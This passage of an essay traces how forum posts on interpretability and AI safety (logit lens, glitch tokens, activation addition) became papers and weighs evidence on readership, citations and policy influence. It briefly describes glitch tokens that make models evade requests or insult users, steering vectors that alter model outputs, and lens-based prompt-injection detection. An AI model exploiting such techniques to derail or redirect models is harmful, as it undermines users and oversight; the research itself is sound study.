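LogitLens(*h*) = LayerNorm(*h*) · *W*

where LayerNorm rescales the numbers and *W* is the matrix that the model itself uses for the final conversion.

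The model's early layers gave nonsense or words of roughly the right kind, its middle layers gave reasonable guesses, and its later layers refined them. After the text "model with 175", the model's intermediate guess was "million" and its final guess was a comma, though the correct word was "billion". Most earlier work on the insides of such models had looked at which words a model attends to, whereas this method showed what it would predict at each layer.

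Readers' comments changed one of the post's conclusions. nostalgebraist first thought that the model discards its input almost at once, because the numbers after the first layer already looked more like the output. A reader called Gurkenglas pointed out that KL divergence, the measure of difference behind those plots, isn't a distance and changes when the two things being compared are swapped. Gurkenglas and another reader, algon33, suggested comparing each layer with the input as well, and nostalgebraist added a section to the post with the results. The input faded less abruptly than it had seemed, and a rare word such as "plasma" stayed visible for many layers, perhaps so that the model could copy it later. A third reader found a paper from a few months earlier that used nearly the same technique on BERT, Google's language model, and asked people to cite both.

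The lens worked badly on some other models. In 2021 nostalgebraist reported that it failed on the GPT-Neo family and published a partial fix in a code notebook. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues took up the problem in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, a preprint of March 2023, two and a half years after the post. They found that on two more models, in over half the layers, the lens's top prediction was often just the token the model had been given as input. The lens was also biased, consistently favouring some tokens more than the model's final output did. This bias was 4 to 5 bits for most layers of one GPT-Neo model, whereas the gap between the final outputs of a small and a large model in the Pythia family was 0.0068 bits.

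Their explanation was that layers represent the same information in different ways, so a conversion designed for the last layer misreads the earlier ones. They therefore trained a small correction for each layer:

TunedLens(*h*) = LogitLens(*A* · *h* + *b*)

The matrix *A* and the offset *b* translate one layer's numbers into the form that the final conversion requires. Training adjusts only *A* and *b*, not the model, until the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. A commenter in 2020 had proposed training a linear model for each layer, but to recover the input, so the proposal was at most a distant precursor.

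Belrose and colleagues tested models with up to 20 billion parameters, about 13 times as many as the largest GPT-2. A trained probe can pick up patterns that the model never uses, so they also checked for this, which the original post had not done. They identified the features that most influenced the lens and removed them from the model. The model's own output tended to change disproportionately, which is good evidence that the lens was reading features the model uses. They also used the lens to detect prompt injections, malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, often with near-perfect accuracy.

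The simpler version is still used alongside the improved one, probably because it needs no training. The 2020 post is required reading for *Week 1* of an interpretability course at Northeastern University. In a course chapter, the Bau Lab, an interpretability group at the same university, credits an "anonymous blog post" with the first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model. On the forums, more than 70 posts and comments link to *interpreting GPT*, ten of them from the first seven months of 2026.

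### Glitch tokens

In February 2023 two new researchers, Cooper and Watkins, reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that a set of tokens made GPT-2 and GPT-3 models malfunction. They had found the tokens while working on a way to generate prompts. When asked to repeat one of them, a model might produce an unrelated word, evade the request or insult the user. Many of the tokens also made GPT-3 give varying answers at a setting that should produce the same answer every time.

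The cause is how developers build a model's vocabulary. They choose the tokens before training, by looking for common strings in a sample of text. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was the username of someone who posted so often in a Reddit group for counting upwards that the string got its own token. If developers leave the group's pages out of the training text, the token hardly ever appears in training, and the model's numbers for it stay close to their random starting values.

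One reader thought a 2019 academic paper on adversarial triggers, short strings that derail a model, had already done the work in the post's prompt-generation half. Another skimmed that paper and found nothing like the strange tokens in the post's other half. Others thought the tokens mattered for safety as a vivid case of a system behaving bizarrely on input unlike its training data.

Fifteen months later, in May 2024, Sander Land and Max Bartolo of the AI company Cohere published *Fishing for Magikarp*, which turned a curiosity into a routine check. Their method searches a model's weights for tokens that seem barely trained, then prompts the model to test whether it can handle them. They ran it on many models from different developers and found that such tokens were common. They presented the work that year at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing.

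Glitch tokens have remained a small subject. Shallow Review's *Black-box safety (understand and control current model behaviour)*, part of an annual survey of technical AI safety, puts them in an area called "model psychopathology", which lists nine papers. The survey's link for glitch tokens goes to a post on a personal blog.

### Activation addition

The lists of numbers inside a model are called activations. The logit lens only reads them, but a researcher can also change them while the model is running. In May 2023 Alex Turner and several colleagues posted a simple way of doing this. They ran GPT-2 on the word "Love" and recorded the activations at one layer, did the same for "Hate", and subtracted the second list from the first. Then they gave the model a new prompt and added the difference to its activations as it worked. If *h* stands for the activations on the new prompt, the calculation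 is

new *h* = *h* + *c* × (*h* for "Love" − *h* for "Hate")

where *c* sets the strength. With *c* = 5 at the sixth layer, the prompt "I hate you because" led to compliments instead of insults. The method needs no training and only two example prompts.

The team disclosed that most of its examples were the best of three attempts, and that the opening one was the best of 30. It also listed failures, including an hour-long search for a vector that would make the model speak French. A reader then built one from Wikipedia sentences that switch from English to French halfway through. Turner tried it on a larger version of the model and found that it worked at some layers, though neither version could write good French. Another reader pressed for a fuller comparison with earlier methods, a common complaint about forum research, and the team expanded that part of the post. A reader from Google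 DeepMind reported that a reading group there had discussed the post and wondered why it wasn't on arXiv, the main server for preprints.

The paper, *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023), appeared by August, three months after the post. The team listed what was new in a second post, *ActAdd steering language models without optimization* (2023). They had tested a vector for weddings on 300,000 web documents, half of them about weddings, and found that it improved the model's predictions on wedding text without harming the rest. With the vector added at the best layer, over 90% of the model's completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% normally. Scores on a general-knowledge test barely changed. The team said they had become more confident that steering leaves a model's other abilities intact, which is useful but not a new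 idea.

Turning this already public idea into a paper took a lot of work. Gavin Leech, a co-author who joined the team as technical writer, recorded 190 hours on the project, or nearly five full working weeks, in a public entry under the preprint's earlier title, *Activation Addition*.

The comparison with rival methods came later still, in a version from October 2024. Turner and colleagues measured how often models produced toxic text, using 1,000 prompts at a time. Steering lowered the average toxicity score of OPT, a model from Meta, from 0.134 to 0.112, while the best competing method reached 0.122. Steering also made the text less fluent. On the newer Llama 3, it lowered the score only from 0.114 to 0.108. The advantage over other methods was therefore modest, and much less striking than the love and hate examples.

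Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, soon extended the method in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2024). They averaged the difference over many pairs of examples instead of relying on one, and applied the method to a chatbot. By 2025, researchers were describing this kind of steering as an alternative to prompting and further training. Leech's entry lists the original paper as a preprint submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, so researchers seem to have adopted the method without waiting for the paper to pass peer review.

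### What the four cases have in common

| Idea | First post | Paper | Lag | Who wrote the paper | What they added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goodhart taxonomy | December 2017 | March 2018 | 10 weeks | The post's author and a collaborator | Definitions, simple models, subtypes |
| Logit lens | August 2020 | March 2023 | 2½ years | Another team | A correction for each layer, larger models, causal tests |
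| Glitch tokens | February 2023 | May 2024 | 15 months | Another team | Automatic detection in many models |
| Activation addition | May 2023 | August 2023 | 3 months | The post's team and a technical writer | Systematic tests, later a comparison with rivals |

The lags fall into two groups because there were two kinds of paper. Garrabrant wrote up his own ideas with help from someone new, as did Turner's team, and each took about three months or less. The papers on the tuned lens and on detecting glitch tokens were new research by people who had noticed a weakness or a gap, and much of the delay came before anyone decided that the problem was worth solving.

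In every case, readers could try the idea almost immediately. Turner's team and nostalgebraist both published notebooks that let anyone rerun their examples. Anyone with access to GPT-3 could type in a glitch token, and readers needed only a proxy in mind to apply Garrabrant's categories. Each idea also had a short, memorable name. An argument about whether advanced AI would seek power gives readers nothing to run, so these cases are a poor guide to how ideas from that sort of post reach research papers.

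It is less clear how much the posts sped up research. The BERT paper used much the same technique some months before the logit lens post, and Turner and colleagues acknowledge that Li and colleagues independently developed a similar method. Without the posts, other researchers would probably have arrived at both techniques before long. The glitch tokens are a stronger case of a post speeding up research, because the behaviour was so strange that nobody had thought to look for it.

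All four are also well-known successes, which is why they can be traced. They show that a post can lead to a paper, but not how often this happens.

### How often posts lead to papers

Researchers could directly measure how often ideas moved from posts into papers by taking a random sample of posts from a single year, say 200 from the Alignment Forum, and looking for later papers that used each one. The best-known surveys of the field's writing have counted and sorted documents instead.

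*Researching Alignment Research* (2022), by Jan Kirchner and colleagues, was an early attempt to map the field. They collected forum posts and academic papers and used software to group them by topic. They found a fast-growing field with several subfields developing in parallel. They also noted that researchers spread their ideas across different media to share them quickly, which made the field hard for newcomers to survey. The study is now mainly of historical interest, since it dates from the start of the surge in AI posts on LessWrong. A collection of posts and papers also does not by itself show which post led to which paper.

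In March 2026, Corm published a much larger survey, *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*. Corm started with about 350 papers that Claude had found, collected about 8,000 more that cited at least three of them, and had Claude read and tag the roughly 3,000 that it confidently classed as AI safety. The database now holds nearly 4,000 papers. Corm, a former financial trader who was new to the field, thought most of them had little substance and suspected that their authors were writing to advance academic careers.

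This method was unlikely to find forum posts, because it adds a document only if a citation database records the papers it cites, and most posts have no such record. Corm acknowledged that the survey under-represents blogs and anything else that isn't on arXiv. The original search turned up only a couple of posts, and Corm had not found a systematic way to add more. In the comments, a maintainer of the Alignment Research Dataset, which grew out of Kirchner's collection, offered its code as a starting point, but warned that the public copy was out of date. The software also did not yet collect comments, the maintainer said, so it would miss contributions like those Gurkenglas and algon33 made to the logit lens.

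Some informal writing isn't meant to become a paper. The scenario *AI 2027*, for instance, was written for a much wider audience than academics. A low rate of posts becoming papers would therefore be hard to interpret, even if someone measured it.

Individual papers show how academics use posts when they cite them. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025), a philosophy paper on the dangers of advanced AI, considers the objection that an AI system might run on a bundle of competing habits rather than pursue a single goal. This view came largely from forum posts, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite several of the writers by surname and year, as they do for journal articles. They say their discussion has to be somewhat speculative, partly because there is so little peer-reviewed work on the topic. Technical papers can use posts for more specific purposes. Belrose and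 colleagues cite nostalgebraist for the method they set out to improve and another forum post for that method's use on model weights. They also cite a 2007 essay by Yudkowsky for the principle that a rational agent's beliefs should not drift in a predictable direction, which they use to explain why the method's bias is a problem.

### What citation counts miss

A reader of the logit lens post guessed that it was the most cited LessWrong post in the academic literature, and wished somebody had figures. Citation counts would be useful, but they would understate the influence of posts.

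A later paper often gets the credit for an idea that first appeared in a post. In 2026, Großmann cited the 2018 paper for Goodhart's law. It was the natural choice because it looks like other academic sources and has a stable record. A count of citations of Garrabrant's post would miss this one, although the paper's four categories come from the post. The original glitch-token post has 18 citations according to the website of MATS, the training programme in which both its authors were fellows. That figure leaves out later authors who cite only Land and Bartolo's paper, whose title refers to the post.

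Successful ideas can also become so familiar that people use them without citing the source, as nobody cites Newton for gravity. The sociologist Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". "Logit lens" is now an ordinary technical term, and a researcher can learn it from a course or a colleague without ever seeing the post. Ideas that influence which experiment someone runs leave even less of a trace. Shallow Review links to a LessWrong post on open problems in emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general. It describes the post as a new agenda that quickly led to a stream of work. That is an expert judgement, and a citation count could easily miss the post's influence if the researchers who followed the agenda cited only one another's papers.

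Some of the loss is clerical. Manheim and Garrabrant cite the original taxonomy at lesserwrong.com, a temporary address LessWrong used during its relaunch. A LessWrong post may also have copies on the Alignment Forum and GreaterWrong, and its author may use a pseudonym, so a database can easily split one work into several or fail to recognise it as a work. Even well-known research groups have this problem. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes on its own website, Transformer Circuits. A former member commenting on Corm's survey had not realised that some of the articles were also on arXiv, because the copies there had almost no citations.

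Citation counts can also overstate a post's influence. Authors sometimes cite a post out of courtesy, or because a colleague points out the resemblance after the work is finished. The reader who found the BERT paper was asking for this kind of citation, and anyone who added one would have credited a paper that had not influenced them. Interviewers could identify such citations by asking authors where they first came across an idea, although people's memories of that are unreliable too.

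## Evidence on who reads the writing and what it changes

Besides earning citations, a piece of public writing can draw attention to research, bring someone into the field or influence what a company or government does. Attention is easy to measure, several teams have run randomised trials on citations, and there are surveys about careers. Decisions by companies and governments matter most, but the evidence on them is mostly anecdotes, many from people who were raising money at the time.

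### Attention

In 2025, its busiest year so far, LessWrong had 4.2 million users and 22 million page views, according to the fundraising appeal Habryka published that December. Chatbots seem to send the site hundreds or thousands of visitors a day.

Most of these people read very little. *The Lightcone is nothing without its people*, the 2024 appeal from Lightcone Infrastructure, the non-profit behind LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, gives rough annual figures of 3 million users, 20 million page views and 12 million minutes of engagement. That averages 4 minutes per user over the year, or 36 seconds per page view. Habryka, who runs Lightcone, put the number of active users between 3,000 and 30,000, at most 1% of the total.

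Nobody has a good description of that smaller group. LessWrong's users run a community survey, but anyone can answer it and most readers don't. *2023 Survey Results* lists 558 responses for 2023, 186 for 2022 and 3,083 for 2016, when the site was nearly inactive. Publicity probably explains these swings better than readership does. In 2023 the organiser advertised the survey in several places in turn, and responses rose and fell with the advertising.

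Traffic figures also can't show whether a link makes people read something they would otherwise have missed. The best test of that comes from economics. McKenzie and Özler (2011), in *The Impact of Economics Blogs*, took 107 papers that one of eight blogs had linked to and looked up how often people viewed and downloaded them each month on RePEc, a large database of economics papers. One of the eight was Overcoming Bias, the blog from which LessWrong grew. They left out papers less than three months old, because a new paper gets publicity from many directions at once. Their model for each paper was, in simplified form,

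views = *α* + *β* × (linked this month) + *γ* × (linked last month) + *δ* × (linked next month)

where each bracket is 1 if true and 0 if not. The paper's usual number of views is *α*, the jump in the month of the link is *β*, and whatever persists into the following month is *γ*. The last term is a check. If *δ* were large, interest in the paper would have risen before the post, and the blogger might only have been following the crowd. It was small for every blog.

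| Blog | Extra abstract views in the month of the link | Extra downloads |
|---|---|---|
| Freakonomics | 466 | 100 (not statistically significant) |
| Paul Krugman | 447 | 83 |
| Marginal Revolution | 295 | 39 |
| Baseline Scenario | 150 | 35 |
| Economix | 134 | 20 |
| Overcoming Bias | 103 | 19 |
| Chris Blattman | 95 | 25 |
| Aid Watch | 68 | 17 |

The average paper in the prestigious series of the US National Bureau of Economic Research got about 10 views and 4 downloads a month on RePEc. A link from Overcoming Bias therefore brought roughly ten months' worth of views at once. The attention didn't last. A 1997 paper on tariffs went from 0.8 downloads a month to 151 when Krugman wrote about it in February 2010, but it was back at 0.8 from April onward.

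Readers of the smaller blogs were more likely to click through to the research. On a given day, 3 to 4% of visitors to Overcoming Bias clicked through to a paper's abstract, compared with only 1 to 2% for Freakonomics or Marginal Revolution. As an academic blog grows, the readers it adds are less interested in the research. This is encouraging for specialist forums, and a reason not to judge them by their total traffic.

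People who click on a paper may still learn nothing from it. To test whether a blog teaches its readers anything, McKenzie and Özler ran an experiment around the launch of Development Impact, a World Bank blog that they wrote with two colleagues. They emailed a random half of 619 graduate students and field workers to recommend the blog. Two months later, 18% of those who had not received the email were reading the blog, and the email raised that share by 10 percentage points. The people who read the blog because of the email thought more highly of the World Bank's research. But they did no better on six hard questions about its posts, on which the control group averaged 0.9 correct answers.

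About 210 of the emailed people answered the follow-up survey, so an increase of 10 percentage points is only about 20 extra readers. An experiment that small could easily miss a moderate gain in knowledge. Its clearest finding is about reputation, which may matter to organisations deciding whether to let their staff blog. The journal version, *Quantifying Some of the Impacts of Economics Blogs* (McKenzie and Özler, 2014), again reported that blogging raises the blogger's profile and changes what readers think of the blogger's institution.

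### Citations

Getting people to open a paper is easier than getting them to cite it. In almost every field researchers have examined, papers with more tweets also have more citations, but an exciting paper would probably attract both anyway. Several teams have therefore chosen at random which papers to promote on Twitter (now X), and their results appear to conflict.

Jessica Luc and colleagues randomly assigned half of 112 articles from heart and chest surgery journals to be promoted on Twitter. *Social Media Improves Cardiothoracic Surgery Literature Dissemination*, the trial's first report, describes how members of a surgeons' network tweeted four of the selected articles a day for 14 days. After a year, the tweeted articles had gained 3.1 citations on average, compared with 0.7 for the others.

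In *Intention to Tweet* (2020), the publishing consultant Phil Davis questioned this. He pointed out that the team had not named its source of citation data, and he could find only 23 of the 56 tweeted articles. (The team later released a list of all 56.) Davis then rebuilt the dataset from a list of titles in an earlier paper. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Tweeting Study Yields No Benefit* (2020), the tweeted articles averaged 5.5 citations about 2.4 years after publication and the others 4.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The sample also contained 16 editorials and 3 reviews, although the team had said it excluded both.

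Luc and two co-authors stood by their results, replying that Davis had measured citations at a different time. They declined to share their data, which they called their intellectual property. Davis (2020), in *Tweeting-Citations Authors Speak, Finally*, answered that because citations don't disappear, a lead of 2.4 citations after one year should still be visible after two, unless the other articles had started ahead or caught up very quickly. Neither is likely when articles are promoted at random. In the comments, Trevor Branch, a fisheries scientist, argued that the two sets of results could not both be true.

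By then, Branch was two years into his own trial. In *Controlled experiment finds no detectable citation bump from Twitter promotion* (Branch, Côté and colleagues, 2024), 11 life scientists with an average of 15,000 followers each picked a journal in their field. Ten times, a random-number generator chose five new papers from each journal. The scientist tweeted about one of them in the usual way and did not tweet about the other four. This gave 110 tweeted papers and 440 controls.

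The average tweet appeared on screens about 3,000 times and led 18 people to click on the paper. At the five journals that supplied figures, downloads were 3.9 times the control level on the day of the tweet and 2.6 times the control level on the day after. Three years later, the tweeted papers averaged 8.6 citations in the Web of Science database and 13.4 in Google Scholar, compared with 8.0 and 12.0 for the controls. Neither difference was statistically significant.

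Branch and colleagues also review three other trials. A public health journal promoted half of 130 papers on its blog and social media accounts. A group of European cardiology journals tweeted half of 694 papers and made those papers free to read for a day. The headache journal *Cephalalgia* promoted 24 papers with press releases, videos and posts on several platforms, and compared them with 24 others.

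| Field | Papers | Promotion | Citations of promoted papers compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery, as published | 112 | Tweets from a network of surgeons | Gained 3.1 instead of 0.7 in a year |
| Surgery, as reconstructed by Davis | 112 | The same | 12% more, not significant |
| Public health | 130 | Journal's blog and social media | 13% more, not significant |
| Cardiology | 694 | Tweets and a day's free access | 12% more, significance disputed |
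| Headache research | 48 | Large publicity campaign | 11% to 19% more, depending on the database |
| Life sciences | 550 | One tweet by a well-followed scientist | 7% to 12% more, not significant |

Apart from the surgeons' published figure, which nobody has managed to reproduce, these results hardly conflict at all. Every estimate lies between 7% and 19%. The trials disagree about whether such a difference is distinguishable from luck, and most were too small to tell. Citation counts vary enormously between papers, so one or two unusually successful papers can shift a group's average. The number of papers that a trial needs in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is roughly

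*n* = 2 × (2.8 × *s* / *d*)²

where *s* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much citations vary from paper to paper, and *d* is the difference to detect. In the cardiology trial *s* was 14.6. To detect a difference of one citation, each group would have needed 2 × (2.8 × 14.6 / 1)², or about 3,300 papers, and it had 347. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Fill in the Blank Leads to More Citations* (2022) put the trial's chance of detecting such an effect at 15%. A trial this small tends to exaggerate any effect that it does find, which may be why the same team reported a benefit of 43% in one paper and 12% in another.

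A tweet therefore probably adds about one citation to a paper that would otherwise have had eight or ten. Branch and colleagues had too few papers to show this. If the true effects were as large as the ones they observed, they would have needed at least 330 tweeted papers to confirm the difference in Google Scholar and 770 in Web of Science.

Studies without random assignment find larger effects. Önder (2023) examined 6,086 columns on VoxEU, a site where economists summarise their research, and estimated that at least one tweet about a column raised citations of the underlying research by 16 to 25%. The estimate uses the timing of a column's publication as a substitute for random assignment, so it is reliable only if timing affects citations only through tweets.

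The study closest to AI safety is *Tweets to Citations* (Weissburg et al., 2024), which covered more than 8,000 machine-learning papers shared by two popular X accounts. The median shared paper had two to three times as many citations as similar papers that the accounts had not shared. Sharing may have caused some of that gap, since machine-learning researchers rely on X far more than fish biologists do. But the people behind the accounts read a great many papers and share the ones that impress them, and matching papers on features such as topic and year can't remove the effect of that selection.

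None of these studies tested a forum. They may understate a forum's effect in one respect, because about half the followers of a large scientific account are members of the public, who don't write papers, whereas many Alignment Forum readers write papers for a living. LessWrong could measure the effect of curating a post if its moderators listed six posts each week and curated three of them at random. They would need more than two years to detect an effect as small as a tweet's.

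### Careers

An essay may help the field more by leading one reader to change career than by gaining a hundred citations. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, has twice surveyed people whose careers it considered especially valuable, asking what had helped them into those careers. It invited respondents individually, and most worked on, or were interested in, improving the long-term future, which includes reducing risks from AI.

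The 2020 survey had 217 respondents. They rated 34 organisations, authors, groups and forums on a scale from −10 (hindered my positive impact a lot) to +10 (helped a lot), with intermediate steps at 1 and 3. Each item's score was

score = sum over respondents of *w* × *r*

where *r* is a respondent's rating and *w* is a weight that reflects how much good Open Philanthropy's staff expected that person's career to do. The staff also asked open questions about what had mattered most in respondents' lives, and ended up with four different measures.

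Eli Rose, in *Introduction & Takeaways*, placed LessWrong in a second tier of influences that did very well on some measures and worse on others. The top tier included the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours, university groups, and the works of Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. The survey asked people to count Yudkowsky's essays separately from LessWrong, so his place in the top tier matters when judging the forum's influence. Books, blog posts and other written works received 20 to 30% of the credit, and organisations 60 to 70%.

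The answers also depended on the question format. Open Philanthropy itself ranked first or second when respondents chose from a list, but 13th or 15th when they named influences unprompted. In a sample of 50 respondents, about a fifth contradicted their earlier answers about what had helped them most. Most of the reported influences dated from 2015 to 2018, so the survey provides a lot of evidence about the old LessWrong but very little about the Alignment Forum, which opened in 2018.

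About 350 people answered the 2023 survey. Lightcone's 2024 appeal reproduces part of the results, showing how many respondents put each item among their top four. About 125 chose 80,000 Hours, 90 chose university groups, 45 chose Yudkowsky's writing and 40 chose the rest of LessWrong. If everyone answered the question, about one respondent in nine chose the rest of LessWrong.

The appeal cites both surveys as evidence that LessWrong is good value. In the 2020 figures, one point of weighted impact corresponded to $46 of spending on the relaunched LessWrong, $88 on 80,000 Hours and $223 on the Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs the EA Forum. For 2023, Habryka divided mentions by budget and got 6.8 mentions per million dollars for Lightcone and 6.4 for 80,000 Hours, while warning, rightly, that this was an abuse of the numbers. The counts are rounded to the nearest five, and rounding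 alone could reverse the order. The budgets also leave out the time of LessWrong's unpaid writers, which is a more basic problem and part of why the site looks cheap.

Rose, who had worked on several of the grants to Lightcone, commented on the appeal and broadly accepted the method. He thought the surveys were good evidence that LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had strongly affected people's careers, but gave reasons for caution. Open Philanthropy invited people who were already doing promising work, so they were likely to have had good experiences. It would not have invited someone whom LessWrong had put off AI safety altogether. The survey asked about harm, but Rose doubted that it captured much. Even among these respondents, organisations and writings associated with the rationalist community, to which LessWrong belongs, drew more negative reactions than others.

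He also asked what would have happened without LessWrong. Some of the same discussions would have taken place elsewhere, perhaps somewhere better. A high average return also doesn't mean that the next dollar does as much good, since users supply most of a forum's value and would still supply some of it if the forum's budget were smaller.

Open Philanthropy had a stake in the answer too, since a funder may like to hear that its grants worked. Its *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023) records $2.59 million over two years for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects. But Open Philanthropy ran the surveys to decide where to put its money, which gave it a reason to want accurate answers, and Rose published the unflattering findings along with the rest.

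A forum can also help people who have already decided to enter the field by giving them material to learn from. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote in 2020 that the Alignment Forum had "improved our pedagogic materials from 0.1 to 3 out of 10". Habryka estimates that in 2017 a newcomer needed more than 200 hours to understand alignment from public sources, if it was possible at all, and that by 2020 they needed 20 to 30. Both assessments are expert impressions, and nobody timed any newcomers.

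Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, said that a major reason he went to work on the research plans of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, was a 2018 post explaining them. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, guessed that most people who entered the field between April 2022 and April 2023 did so mainly because of one bleak post by Yudkowsky. Hubinger was describing his own decision, while Wentworth was generalising from occasional conversations. ChatGPT was also released during that year and may have drawn people into the field.

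### Decisions by companies and governments

The most widely read piece of public writing on AI risk in 2025 was *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how advanced AI might develop, published in April on its own website rather than on a forum. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, wrote it with help from Scott Alexander, and Lightcone designed the site. By December it had attracted about 5 million users and 10 million page views. LessWrong had slightly fewer users that year but more than twice as many page views, about five per user compared with two for *AI 2027*, whose visitors mostly came to read one document.

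The December 2025 appeal adds that two YouTube videos about the scenario had roughly 9 million and 4 million views, that perhaps 100 million people had encountered it in some form, and that the US vice president had read it. Reaching the vice president is an achievement for an independent group of forecasters, but it is evidence of attention. To show influence on policy, someone would have to identify a decision that would have gone differently without the scenario.

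Habryka makes larger claims for LessWrong. In the 2024 appeal, he lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, DeepMind and xAI as the biggest AI companies and says that ideas from the site have heavily influenced the leaders of at least four of them. He may be right, but he is an interested party and chose which examples to show. Lightcone was asking for about $3 million, and a year later he wrote that it would probably shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million.

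The examples vary in how strongly they show influence. Dominic Cummings, formerly the British prime minister's chief adviser, has talked about the effect of a LessWrong post on the government's response to COVID. This example comes closest to showing an effect on a decision, but it wasn't about AI. Matt Clifford, who helped to prepare the British government's 2023 AI safety summit, said that the risks people in China wanted to discuss were strikingly similar to those in a LessWrong or EA Forum post. He didn't know how much of the similarity came from the forums, and it could also have come from meetings that Chinese and Western experts had been holding for some time. The head of the US Federal Trade Commission once answered a question about her "p(doom)", her estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The term began in LessWrong comments, so this is good evidence that the site's vocabulary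 has spread, though it doesn't indicate that the site's arguments persuaded her.

The claim about company leaders is plausible, because the founders of several AI companies moved in the same circles as LessWrong's writers. But these leaders went on to build the kind of systems that many of those writers warn about, and reading about the power of advanced AI may have made some of them keener to build it. Habryka concedes in the same fundraising appeal that the wider community's negative effects may be as large as its positive ones.

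Economics bloggers, who had far larger audiences, struggled to name any effect on policy. When McKenzie and Özler asked them for examples, Gregory Mankiw, a former adviser to President George W. Bush, could think of nothing specific. Steven Levitt of Freakonomics recalled many cases where a post should have affected policy, but "none where we actually did". The few successes looked more like investigative journalism than economic analysis. David Roodman showed that the lending site Kiva didn't work the way it implied, the *New York Times* picked up the story, and Kiva changed its website. Justin Wolfers publicised a paper on errors in US census data, and the Census Bureau most likely corrected them as a result. In both cases a blogger exposed a specific mistake that somebody had the power to fix, which arguments about the risks of future AI systems seldom do.

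Blogs may also have influence through people too junior for anyone to ask about it. In the same study's survey, 34% of World Bank economists outside the research department who read blogs said that in the past month a post had changed their view of how effective some policy was. The share was 44% among aid workers in the field and 10% among assistant professors, who know the research better. These figures are self-reported, and only 43 of the World Bank economists answered the survey, but they suggest that blogs change the views of people who carry out policy more often than those of people who study it.

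Luke Muehlhauser, who makes AI policy grants at Open Philanthropy, thinks public argument is a small part of what is needed. He lists the most concrete progress so far: the network of government AI safety institutes, the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies' own safety policies, export controls on advanced chips, and some technical research. He says this came mostly from dozens of people who worked for years out of public view. He still wants people who expect disaster to say so loudly and often, because he sees a lack of political will as the greatest obstacle. But he doubts that argument can achieve much more while the evidence is unclear and AI has caused so few deaths.

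Muehlhauser also has an interest here, since he funds the kind of work he praises. He grants that many of those dozens of people had been influenced by reading about AI risk years earlier. If so, the surveys of careers are indirect evidence about policy. Influence on policy through careers would be one of the most valuable effects of public writing and one of the hardest to trace. For example, an essay from 2015 could have led a student to a government job where they helped draft a rule in 2024, even if no other official had read the essay.

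One LessWrong commenter argued that *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, did more good as separate websites than they would have as forum posts. Each had a short address that people could share and a PDF download button. A government official who follows a link to a forum finds usernames, karma scores and a comment thread, and may not know how to interpret them. The commenter acknowledged that a forum post is better when a campaign needs the forum's own readers to act, as with some posts about SB 1047, a Californian AI safety bill.

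This is sensible advice, but two famous successes are weak evidence for it. Most freestanding websites get hardly any visitors, and both of these had well-connected authors, dramatic forecasts and heavy press coverage. Habryka gives Lightcone 30% of the credit for *AI 2027*'s impact, mainly because of the design, but he is judging his own team's work. The *AI 2027* team also didn't have to choose between the two kinds of site. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, had been posting forecasts on LessWrong since at least 2021, and other researchers there had spent years giving him feedback on them.

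## Forum discussion compared with peer review

Peer reviewers look for mistakes before a paper comes out, partly so that people outside the field know somebody competent has checked it. On a forum, most of the checking happens after publication, and outsiders have trouble telling how thorough it was. A government official, for example, may not understand a karma score but will usually have some idea what a scientific journal is.

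### Four ways to publish one result

Suppose the researcher with the small interpretability experiment could publish it in any of four forms.

| | Forum post | Preprint | Conference paper | Journal article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate for established users | Usually days | Three months or more | Often longer still |
| Who checks | Any reader who wants to, afterwards | A volunteer moderator | Reviewers from the conference's pool | Experts whom an editor picks |
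| Depth of checking | Anything from none to line-by-line criticism | A quick look | Uneven and often rushed | Often thorough, but reviewers may not know alignment research |
| Openness to outsiders | High, though a moderator approves first posts | Newcomers need an endorsement | Open to anyone who can write in the expected style | The same |
| Credit | Karma and a reputation within the field | Citations | The main credential in machine learning | The main credential in most other sciences |
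| Permanence | The author can edit it, and it depends on one site | A lasting record of each version | A final version | A final version |

The clearest advantage of a forum is speed. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, an article on the field's distance from universities, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety non-profit Apollo Research says that even the fastest conferences take about three months. By then, most people may have stopped using the model studied in an experiment.

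A preprint avoids the wait for peer review but gets very little checking. According to Physics Today, about 300 volunteers screen arXiv submissions for AI-generated junk and anything that isn't a scientific paper. The astronomer Ralph Wijers spent about 30 seconds on each paper when he was a moderator. A widely read forum post may have had far more scrutiny than a preprint, even though the preprint looks much more like a journal article.

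ArXiv has also become harder for newcomers to submit to. An email address from a university or similar institution used to be enough, but since 21 January 2026 first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established author in their field (Library Learning Space, 2026).

The researchers who announced the peer-reviewed Alignment journal in March 2026 see problems with conferences, traditional journals and forums. They think machine-learning conferences rely on a limited pool of hurried reviewers who have little reason to try hard, and favour short-term gains in what AI can do over long-term understanding. They consider traditional journals slow, expensive and often unfamiliar with alignment. On forums, they think only the most popular work reliably gets a deep reading from experts. They are promoting an alternative to all three, but their point about forums fits the New Year's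 Eve experiment that got 8 points and no comments.

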